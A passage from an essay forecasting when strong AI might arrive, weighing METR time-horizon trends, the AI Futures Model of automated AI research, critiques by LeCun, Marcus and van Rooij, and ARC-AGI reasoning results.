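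Errors in the measured task lengths have a limited effect on the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. Errors as large as the differences between METR's human testers could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the faster rate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which would bias the doubling time.

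Doubling the length of tasks that AI can complete is not always equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how much harder tasks become for AI as they take humans longer. Difficulty hardly increases between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The leading models moved through this range in 2023 and 2024, so some of their apparent progress in those years was easier to achieve. The later growth, from 40 minutes to many hours, does not have this problem.

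### How AI research could speed itself up

None of these dates accounts for AI speeding up AI research. That possibility is central to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues in which a leading company fully automates its programming and then reaches superintelligence within 2027. The automated programmers let the company run more experiments and improve its models sooner. The improved models then take over more of the research, including choosing experiments, and each generation helps build the next.

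The argument still holds if the process happens later than 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI was progressing at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, later revised to about 75%. They calculate that at 65%, the step from automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They also expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would delay it further before counting any help from AI.

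The AI Futures Model simulates this story. The AI Futures Project published an improved version in December 2025 and updated its forecasts in April, August and November 2026. The simulation first estimates how much effective compute it would take to produce an Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that the leading company would sooner fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for code.

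The model originally used METR's time horizon to set that level, but nobody knows which time horizon, if any, amounts to an Automated Coder. Forecasters also disagree about whether the growth in task length will speed up, and that assumption can move the forecast date a great deal. In the August update, the Project added two other ways to set the level and gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers.

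Its simplest version uses three numbers. The Project assumes that the extra speed due to AI, which is uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo's best guesses in August were that uplift was 2, that the extra speed was doubling every five months, and that uplift would be 20 at the Automated Coder stage. On those guesses, the extra speed must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. That puts the Automated Coder stage at about May 2028.

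If current uplift is only 1.2, the date is just a year later, about May 2029. If the doubling time is ten months instead of five, the date moves to early 2030. With both changes, it falls just after the five-year window.

The result therefore depends heavily on the doubling time, for which the evidence is poor. Surveys of Anthropic's staff put uplift at 1.25 and, seven months later, at 4, which would mean a doubling every two months. The Project treated part of this rise as a one-off jump from an unusually large model, and Kokotajlo lengthened the estimated doubling time further in deference to other researchers' judgement. The resulting estimate is a reasonable guess, but it is still based on employees' impressions of their own productivity.

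The other new method uses revenue. The leading AI company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from about 40 AI tests. The Project extends that trend to the revenue it would expect a company with an Automated Coder to earn. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company reserves for customers.

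After the Automated Coder stage, the main factor in the simulation is research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, which improves the algorithms. Better algorithms raise effective compute, which in turn improves taste. In August the Project also added a delay for training a new model before such improvements can take effect, which made very fast take-offs less likely.

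The August forecasts were otherwise only slightly earlier than before. One of the forecasters, Brendan Halstead, thought the simulation understated the uncertainty. He lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60% to allow for factors it leaves out.

The November update was much more dramatic. METR had just estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR thought AI caused most of the increase. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI's share amounts to a 1.7-fold acceleration. They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. At that stage, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the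 best human team working without AI.

They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such a system could do all white-collar work, so it would count as strong AI under almost any definition that doesn't require physical skill.

Several simpler calculations in the update give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of them use measurements or staff reports from the same company, Anthropic. The simulation had also badly underestimated progress over a short period. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had put the chance of an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November at under 4%. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge this openly and have not settled on an explanation. The error is a reason to expect strong AI sooner, but also to trust the simulation's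 exact dates less.

### Tidy tasks and messy work

METR's tasks differ from most paid work in ways that favour AI. They involve no other people, the goal is clear from the start, and a program can score the answer. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* adds that few of the tasks limit resources or punish mistakes, and argues that the results are almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, since a trend in well-specified programming is evidence about a large and well-paid kind of work. But METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

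METR's human testers also start its tasks without knowing the code, as a new contractor would. Wiblin estimates that someone who worked with that code every day might need only a tenth of the time. A task that METR rates at three hours could therefore take that person about twenty minutes.

AI does worse on tests of whole jobs than on tests of single tasks. Wiblin compared several tests in July 2026. On short professional assignments from 44 occupations, AI graders preferred the human answer to the best model's less than 5% of the time. In a simulated vending-machine business, the models made about $10,000, while the test's designers thought a good human player could make more than $60,000. An AI managing a real café in Stockholm hired two baristas and dealt with Swedish bureaucracy, but it sometimes forgot to order the day's food. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two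 months. Most new cafés fail too, as Wiblin points out, and this one opening at all is some evidence of progress.

The companies' own research now provides better evidence. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in March and 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. A logistic curve through these figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. Agents' horizons on real research work therefore seem to be shorter than those METR measured, but growing at a similar rate.

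The same figures look much less favorable to the argument at 80% success. The curve gives a horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, a doubling time of roughly 19 months. This is a crude estimate, because it extends a line through two points well beyond both of them. But *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) also estimates 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for vague or impossible tasks, and 9 minutes for Google. It finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend suggests.

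Going from 16 minutes to a working month takes 9.3 doublings. Reaching a working month by the end of 2031 would require each doubling to take at most about 6.7 months. METR's recent rate is fast enough, but the rate estimated from OpenAI's figures is too slow.

Naam calculates that METR-style estimates for current models are 33 times OpenAI's real figure. Part of that gap may come from a difference in units, because METR times people who are new to the code. If people who know the code are ten times faster, the remaining gap is about threefold. OpenAI's researchers also choose what to give their agents, and they probably hand over harder work as the agents improve, which would keep the success rate down. Both points weaken Naam's conclusion, but reliability remains a concern.

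METR's productivity trials come closer to measuring practical value. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* describes an early-2025 trial in which experienced developers took 19% longer when they used AI. People still quote this result, but the models tested are now nearly two years old. A later METR study found that AI made developers 4% to 20% faster. METR considered these figures too low because developers who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part.

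The newest trial, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody worked without AI, so the trial does not measure AI's total benefit, and a script's running time is unusually easy to measure. Even so, a gain of that size between two models released in the same year is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is still slowing programmers down.

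### From software to all cognitive work

Even if AI can complete month-long software projects by 2029, it won't be strong AI until it also matches people at teaching, negotiating, managing and everything else they do with their minds. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential growth but time horizons of very different lengths. METR expects horizons across all valuable work to span several orders of magnitude.

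The delay this implies depends on the growth rate. If AI's horizon in some field is a hundredth of its horizon in software, the field is 6.6 doublings behind. AI would reach a horizon of one working month in that field, at 80% success, in mid-2030 if the horizon doubles every four months, but not until 2033 if it doubles every seven. So even if the horizon grows exponentially at the same rate in every field, strong AI by 2031 isn't guaranteed, and some fields may not follow the trend.

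Much other work is harder to check than programming, and so harder to improve through reinforcement learning. A business strategy may take years to succeed or fail, and people may still disagree about whether it was a good decision. Models did poorly on the judgement tasks in METR's November update. When asked to design new tests of AI, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

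People who expect strong AI soon know that it must do more than program. They expect automated researchers to find better training methods for other skills, which would speed up AI's progress in other professions. But choosing a research direction requires judgement that nobody can quickly check. AI would need some of this judgement, which it now lacks, before it could take over the research that is supposed to develop it.

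That difficulty may be small. Automated researchers could make up for mediocre judgement with speed and numbers, or training on programming and mathematics could improve their judgement as a side effect. Wiblin considers the size of that effect one of the main unresolved questions. The companies may know more from their own experiments, but he has not seen them publish it. In July 2026 he considered fully automated AI research plausible in 2028 if current trends continued, but he still saw a real chance that the transition would last until the mid-2030s.

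## The case that present methods fall short of strong AI

Some well-known researchers think further scaling will never turn today's language models into strong AI. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, argues that these models do not adequately understand the physical world and cannot plan. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that neural networks fail on cases too unlike their training data. A group led by the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij has published what it describes as a proof that learning human-like behaviour from examples is infeasible. If any of them is right, the trend in task length will flatten before AI matches people at everything, unless someone finds a better method first.

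### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun left Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which has raised $1.03 billion to build an alternative to language models. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he regards language models as a dead end. In March 2026 he said they were becoming really good at generating code, but that this would not lead to human-level intelligence "at all" (The News, *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*).

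Yann LeCun bases part of his argument on a calculation about data, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* after an interview in November 2026. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (words or word fragments), which is nearly all the public text on the internet. At three bytes each, that is 60 to 90 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second, so the child has taken in about 115 terabytes through the eyes alone, more than the largest models get from text. LeCun concludes that text alone will never produce human-level AI, because it leaves out most of what children learn about objects, space and causes. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus raised a related objection to the AI of the 1960s.

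But the size of a signal in bytes can be very different from how much anyone can learn from it. One moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, while text is a summary of what people have seen and worked out. Children born blind receive almost none of those 115 terabytes and still grow up with normal intelligence. The leading models also train on images and on the results of their own actions with software tools, so an argument about text alone covers only part of their training.

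LeCun also says that predicting the next token does not give a system a world model, an internal model that predicts how actions change a situation. Small experiments suggest that it can. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity, the model's choice of moves changed to fit the altered board. But Othello has only 64 squares and no hidden forces, so the experiment does not show how well text can teach a model about a kitchen or a building site.

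One of LeCun's predictions on this point has failed. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a model trained on text, however powerful, would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. By 2023, language models were answering such questions correctly, so text evidently contains more everyday physics than he thought.

LeCun now emphasises physical skill and how much data machines need to acquire it. After the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, he replied to claims that superintelligence had arrived. In a post quoted in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), he pointed out that no car can yet drive itself everywhere without human help, although companies have billions of hours of driving data and most 17-year-olds learn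 to drive in about 20 hours. Other users objected that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of practice with the physical world, and that driverless taxis already carry passengers. LeCun is right that machines learn much less efficiently than people. But an inefficient learner can still match people wherever there is enough data, and strong AI does not require bodily skill.

LeCun's claim about planning looks weaker than it did. A model that predicts one token at a time doesn't have to act on its first idea, because it can reason in writing before it answers. An agent that finishes a twelve-hour programming task must be able to plan in some practical sense. His objection is more convincing for actions that are hard to put into words, such as moving a hand around a cup.

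### Whether errors multiply

Since 2023 LeCun has also argued in lectures that small errors must ruin long answers. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course for good. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

A system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step job 37% of the time and a 1,000-step job about once in 23,000 attempts. With higher accuracy per step, the success rate still falls as jobs get longer, but more slowly.

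The formula assumes that errors are independent, equally likely at every step, and impossible to correct later. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) makes the last assumption explicit in a formal version of the argument, which assumes that adding more text can never bring an answer closer to the correct one. This is reasonable for a wrong figure in a report that the model has already sent, but it poorly describes a draft that the model can reread and change.

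If a model notices and repairs 90% of its mistakes, the decline is still exponential, but it is ten times slower.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reject the assumption of equal error rates. They argue that a few key tokens decide whether an answer is right, while the rest are almost certain once the context is clear. This gives two error rates:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

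Here k is the number of key tokens, which grows more slowly than the length of the answer. If 20 of 1,000 tokens are key, each with a 1% error rate, and errors on the rest are negligible, the answer is correct 82% of the time. The simple formula gives 0.004%. Arbuzov and colleagues add that wrong answers tend to vary between attempts, so a majority vote over several attempts removes many of them.

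Errors can also make later errors more likely, because a mistake stays in the text the model uses for its next step. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a rough formula in which the failure rate grows by a constant percentage at every step. At 5% growth, a failure rate of 0.1% reaches about 12.5% by the hundredth step. The 5% is only an example, but *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) measured a similar effect on long, repetitive tasks. Errors became more frequent as the output grew, and accuracy collapsed beyond a certain length instead of declining steadily. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) proposes using reinforcement learning to teach a model to erase faulty steps.

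Mathematical results from autumn 2026 show how well a language model can correct its own mistakes. OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems, and it fully solved about 6% of them, according to figures in *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). Each result took very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens. If a single bad token ruined an attempt, a 6% success rate over a million tokens would require fewer than three bad tokens per million. Language models make far more mistakes than that, so this one must have recovered from many of them.

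Compounding errors therefore don't rule out long chains of reasoning, but they remain a serious problem in work where nothing reveals a mistake. A program that fails its tests produces an error message, but the AI managing the Stockholm café got no such message when it forgot to order the day's food.

### LeCun's alternative

In 2022 LeCun proposed the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, as a way to build world models. Some world models predict future video pixel by pixel. According to *GURU* (2026), LeCun objects that this uses up capacity on details that don't matter for planning. A car's camera records the leaves on the trees beside the road, but driving only requires knowing where the road goes and what is moving on it. A JEPA model omits details like the leaves and predicts a compressed description of what comes next.

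*Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) uses a version for robots, which learns from recordings of actions and their results:

1. A network called the encoder turns the current observation into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes it.
2. A second network, the predictor, takes this embedding and an action and outputs the embedding it expects next.
3. The encoder turns the observation that actually followed into an embedding too.
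4. The training program adjusts both networks to reduce the difference between the two embeddings.

If E is the encoder, P the predictor, o the observation and a the action, the program minimises

‖P(E(oₜ), aₜ) − E(oₜ₊₁)‖² + λR

The last term prevents the encoder from giving every observation the same list of numbers, which would make the predictions always perfect but useless. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) calls this representation collapse. R penalizes it, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

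To plan, the robot encodes an image of the goal and tries sequences of actions in the predictor, feeding each predicted embedding back in to get the next. It chooses the sequence predicted to end closest to the goal. This is much faster than generating video. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that one JEPA model takes about 16 seconds per action, while a comparable pixel-based method takes about four minutes.

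JEPA world models have produced modest results so far. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) describes earlier planning performance as "promising yet still limited". In June, Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that new papers from LeCun's circle supported the theory behind JEPA but showed that current models were still brittle.

His newest paper, published with Randall Balestriero and Kerda Varaku on 18 November, is about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Infobae's *Más allá de ChatGPT* (2026) explains the problem with a boat that an unknown current pushes off course. The task is to work out where the boat would have ended up on another heading in the same current. The paper proves that a world model trained only on what actually happened cannot do this by itself, however much data it has. The solution is to combine the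 model's predictions for both headings with the observed outcome. In the simplest case, if the boat ended up 200 metres further east than predicted, you add the same 200 metres to the prediction for the other heading. In four physics simulators, the method raised the share of variation that the model explained from 38–46% to 86–96%. This is an advance in causal reasoning, but it is still far from being able to do professional work.

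Other supporters of world models have chosen different designs. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi released PAN 2 a week earlier. According to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026), PAN 2 also predicts changes in an internal representation, but then turns these predictions back into video so that people can compare them with reality.

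LeCun hopes his approach will lead "perhaps all the way to human intelligence", but he said in June that "it's not going to happen next year", according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026). He also said that building better language models could be one path, though "kind of a slow way", which is a much milder judgement than "dead end".

### Marcus on generalisation

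Marcus has been making his main argument since the 1990s. In 1998 he described a test in which a neural network learns to copy binary numbers from examples that are all even, and so all end in 0. A person who sees these examples infers that the output is always the same as the input, and can then copy an odd number. The network, given an odd number, still puts a 0 at the end, because that was the right answer in every example. In Marcus's terms, it interpolates between the cases it has seen and never learns a rule that applies to every number.

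Ordinary computer programs, algebra and logic do work with such rules. Marcus therefore wants neurosymbolic systems, in which neural networks recognise patterns and symbolic software reasons and plans. François Chollet, who designs tests of abstract reasoning, has also long doubted that scaling alone would be enough.

Marcus's favourite recent example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, it takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Apple researchers found in 2025 that reasoning models could solve it with a few disks but failed completely with more. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus adds a Tufts University experiment with models that control robots. On a three-block version of the puzzle, a neurosymbolic system succeeded 95% of the time and the best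 purely neural model 34%. On a four-block version that was new to all of them, the neurosymbolic system succeeded 78% of the time and the neural models never succeeded.

Occasional slips could also explain the Apple result. A model that knows the rule but gets only 99.9% of its moves right would solve the puzzle 88% of the time with seven disks (127 moves), 36% with ten (1,023 moves) and practically never with fifteen (32,767 moves). Judged by its success rates alone, the model would seem never to have learned the rule. The Tufts result is harder to explain this way, because four blocks need only 15 moves.

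A language model with access to a computer can avoid the problem by writing and running a short program that solves the puzzle for any number of disks. The program supplies the kind of rule that Marcus says neural networks lack. Whether the model itself has generalised hardly matters for a forecast of what AI systems can do, though it is an interesting question for cognitive science. Agent software already lets every leading model write and run programs, so in that sense these systems are partly neurosymbolic. Marcus sees that as vindication, and in *Yann LeCun, longtime critic of neurosymbolic approaches, changes teams* he welcomed LeCun's decision to join what sounded like a neurosymbolic company.

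Proof checkers are the most successful symbolic tools so far. Lean, the best known, checks whether every step of a proof written in its formal language follows from logical rules. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), Marcus calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but doubts that the method will work elsewhere. The proof took months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician and relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that hundreds of people wrote over many years. Biology, business and robotics have nothing similar. Marcus compares the proof to the 1997 victory of IBM's Deep Blue over the world chess champion, which led to little outside chess.

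The comparison with Deep Blue is too harsh, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while general-purpose language models produced the mathematics. Lean can reject a bad proof, but a person or a model still has to come up with a good one. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI's model did this in most areas of mathematics, usually from a single prompt. Leech and colleagues found that only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof.

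Lean seems to make the results more reliable, since the three papers that OpenAI withdrew had no Lean proofs. It may also have played a larger part in training than the published papers show. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026), Marcus complains that OpenAI said almost nothing about its procedure. He writes that the new system could therefore be a real step toward AGI or a clever use of Lean with "no generality whatsoever". Nobody outside the company can tell which until OpenAI publishes more or the same model makes similar progress in fields without a proof checker.

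Even in mathematics, a checker only guarantees the formal version of a proof. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof doesn't correspond to the written paper, according to *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026). Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution, so the mismatch is probably not fatal. But someone has to check that formal statements mean what they are supposed to. In medicine or business, most of the difficulty is in describing the situation correctly, and no existing checker can do that.

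Marcus also argues, with Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro, that high scores on tests, and even solutions to open mathematical problems, are not evidence of general intelligence. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they define general intelligence as robust and flexible competence across a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones. This is a good reason to deny that AGI already exists. It is a weaker reason to doubt that AGI will arrive within five years, especially as Mertens and colleagues found AI improving across thousands of different work tasks at once.

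Marcus's record as a forecaster is mixed. In March 2022, a year before GPT-4 came out, he published the essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". Later that year he predicted that in 2029 AI would still be unable to turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. That prediction has not yet failed, but it now looks very unlikely to hold. His 2024 prediction that checkable methods would help more in mathematics than in other fields has been right so far.

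He also predicts no AGI this decade, and he endorses Hassabis's estimate of five to ten years from January 2026, a range that begins in 2031. His position therefore allows for strong AI in the last year of the five-year window.

### A claimed proof that learning is intractable

*Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) makes the much stronger claim that creating human-level AI by learning from data is computationally intractable, which means that the computing time needed grows impractically fast as the problem gets larger. On this view, AI systems built in the near future are at best "decoys" that resemble human thought without reproducing it.

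The argument is about an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw examples of situations and human responses from a probability distribution. Her task is to find a program, no longer than a set limit, that gives acceptable responses to new situations slightly more often than random guessing. The margin over chance can be tiny, as long as it doesn't shrink too fast as situations become more complex. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that real engineers, who work under worse conditions, face a task at least as hard as hers.

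They prove that her task is hard by linking it to the problem Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a source of examples, each a string of bits x with a label y of 0 or 1. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the problem is to find out which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would give fast methods for a huge class of problems that experts believe have none. If Dr Ingenia had a fast method for her task, she could run it on these examples. Finding a program that beat chance would mean that the first case was true, and failing to find one would point to the second. She would have solved an NP-hard problem quickly, so if the experts are right, no such method can exist.

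The results of autumn 2026 did not disprove that belief. The Hindustan Times article reports that OpenAI's model disproved the exponential time hypothesis, but that hypothesis was a stronger assumption about how long such problems must take to solve.

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, accepts that arbitrary patterns can be impossible to learn efficiently, but argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the meaning of D changes partway through the argument. The informal description defines D as the distribution of human responses to situations, while the proof allows D to be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. For example, chess players make legal moves and speakers mostly follow grammar. A method could learn these patterns and still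 fail on the artificial examples in Perfect-vs-Chance.

Guerzhoy shows the problem with the proof by replacing "human-like behaviour" with "recognising the pictures in ImageNet", a well-known collection of labelled photographs. Every step still works, so the proof would also show that learning to recognise these pictures is intractable, yet neural networks have been doing so since 2012. The same reasoning would imply that even learning to tell whether an image is brighter or darker than average grey is intractable.

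A problem that is hard in the worst case can be easy in the case at hand, and it is a mistake to confuse the two. For example, checking whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together is NP-hard in general, but easy if each condition involves only two variables. Human behaviour may also be an easy case, or at least easier than the worst one.

To avoid this, van Rooij and colleagues could argue that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones designed to be unlearnable, such as encryption. Guerzhoy replies that people have little working memory and need pen and paper for long calculations. If the training data include the written steps, learning becomes much easier. A new proof would also need to define human-like behaviour mathematically and account for inductive bias, the built-in tendency of a learning method to find some patterns more easily than others. Image-recognition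 networks, for example, learn well partly because their structure suits natural images.

The short summary in Neerlandistiek (2024) limits the theorem to cases "without additional assumptions on the class of models", but engineers make such assumptions every time they design a network. Guerzhoy's objection only removes a supposed proof that AGI is impossible, and he doesn't claim to have proved that it is possible. Even a corrected theorem might not matter much for strong AI, which has to do cognitive work as well as people but doesn't have to imitate them, just as a chess program can beat every human player without predicting human moves.

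### What researchers as a group think

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people for its March 2025 report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). Of those who answered, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current AI approaches would lead to AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 67% of the participants worked at universities and 53% lived in North America. The report's panel of 24 experienced researchers listed weaknesses of current methods in long-term planning, causal reasoning, memory of past events, continual learning and interaction with the physical world.

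The survey records opinion from before the rapid progress of 2026. Reasoning models were then only a few months old, and many people argued, as TechSpot reported, that returns on investment in scaling were diminishing. It is also unclear what would count as scaling up "current approaches". Someone thinking of the language models of early 2025 might consider a model trained with months of reinforcement learning a new approach.

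The closest recent equivalent is the Cybernews poll of October 2026, in which 52.4% of researchers said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. Playtech reports that another 26.2% thought current methods might be enough and 19.4% thought they were enough. Only 3.9% said AGI is impossible. Opinion may have become more favourable to existing methods since 2025, but the size of any change is unclear because the two surveys were small and had different questions and participants.

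### How soon a new idea could come

Even if strong AI needs a new idea, it could still arrive within five years. Ideas in AI have sometimes led to major results within a few years of being published. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to build GPT-3 three years later. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem two years later.

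A sceptic also needs to estimate how quickly the missing ideas could be found and turned into strong AI. Suppose that each idea takes ten years to find on average, with the same chance of discovery every year, and that people search for all of them at the same time. If turning them into strong AI takes two years, they must all be found by the end of 2029. If AI tripled the pace of discovery, the average wait for each idea would fall to three years and four months.

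| Missing ideas | Chance of strong AI by the end of 2031 | If AI triples the pace of discovery |
|---|---|---|
| One | 26% | 59% |
| Two | 7% | 35% |
| Three | 2% | 21% |

These figures are only illustrative, but they show how much depends on the number of missing ideas. Strong AI by 2031 is quite plausible if only continual learning is missing, but unlikely if everything on the AAAI panel's list is missing, unless one discovery would fix several weaknesses at once. Some of the ideas may already exist. LeCun thinks he has had the most important one. If he is right, the remaining question is how long it will take to make it work.

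People disagree about whether AI can help to find the rest. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues, in a paper mentioned by IT之家, that language models cannot replace human genius because they cannot make the necessary creative leap. The mathematical results of 2026 are evidence that AI can produce at least some new ideas. Ideas in AI research are harder to check than a proof but easier to check than a business strategy, since a researcher can test many of them by training a small model for a few hours. But some ideas work in small models and fail in large ones, and finding that out can take months and a lot of computing power.

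## How well AI systems now reason abstractly

Abstract reasoning means finding a rule from a few examples and applying it in an unfamiliar setting. A child does this when she knows "walked" and "jumped", hears the made-up verb "blick" and says "blicked". Many sceptics thought neural networks could not do this. In Marcus's copying test, for example, a network trained to copy even numbers fails to copy odd ones. As of late 2026, the leading systems solve nearly all the puzzles that researchers designed to expose this weakness, and they have settled mathematical questions that people had failed to answer for decades. People still disagree about how far the ability extends beyond puzzles and proofs.

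### Intelligence as efficient learning

The best-known tests of abstract reasoning rest on an unusual definition of intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence in a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning. A chess program may play well without being good at learning, because its developers can write the skill into it or train it on millions of recorded games. In an interview quoted in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), Chollet described intelligence as a process and skill as its output.

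He therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. For systems that reach the same level of skill, a simplified version of his formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of: generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant knowledge that developers built into the system, and experience is the relevant data it received while learning. Generalisation difficulty increases as the test situations differ more from anything in that data. If two programs start with the same built-in knowledge and become equally good at a new card game, one after 20 hands and the other after 20 million, the first counts as far more intelligent.

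The full formula measures all these quantities by the length of the shortest computer program that does a given job, which nobody can calculate in general. Chollet instead built a test that requires few priors and little experience of anyone who takes it. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. They require only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, without language or facts about the world.

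### One puzzle

Each puzzle typically shows two to six examples of an input grid and the matching output grid. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. In one of the public training puzzles, every input is a three-by-three grid and every output is nine by nine. One of its examples looks like this, with ■ for a coloured square:

```
Input      Output

■·■        ■·■···■·■
···        ·········
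·■·        ·■·····■·
           ·········
           ·········
           ·········
           ···■·■···
           ·········
           ····■····
```

The output contains three copies of the small pattern, so the rule might be "make three copies and arrange them in a triangle". It might also be "replace each coloured square with a copy of the whole pattern and each empty square with an empty block". Another example rules out the first rule, because its input has seven coloured squares and its output has seven copies. The test input has six coloured squares, and the solver must get all 81 squares of the output right.

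No single step is hard. But the next puzzle has a completely different rule, such as letting objects fall or deleting everything except the largest shape, so memorising this one doesn't help.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle takes a person about 30 seconds, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests. In a 2024 study at New York University, the average participant solved 64% of the harder public puzzles.

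Computers made slow progress for five years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. The best entry in 2024 reached 53.5% with test-time training, which briefly trains a model on each puzzle's examples before it answers. Language models that answered without writing out their reasoning did badly throughout, even as they grew larger.

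In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 88%, at an estimated cost of $4,500 per puzzle. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of 82 approaches, found that a year later the cost had fallen to $12, largely because systems made fewer attempts in parallel. By July 2026, a Chinese model was scoring 89% at two cents per puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*.

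Ten entries in ARC Prize's *Results* since June 2026 have the same ARC-AGI-1 score, 98.5%. This may mean that the last few unsolved puzzles are ambiguous or faulty.

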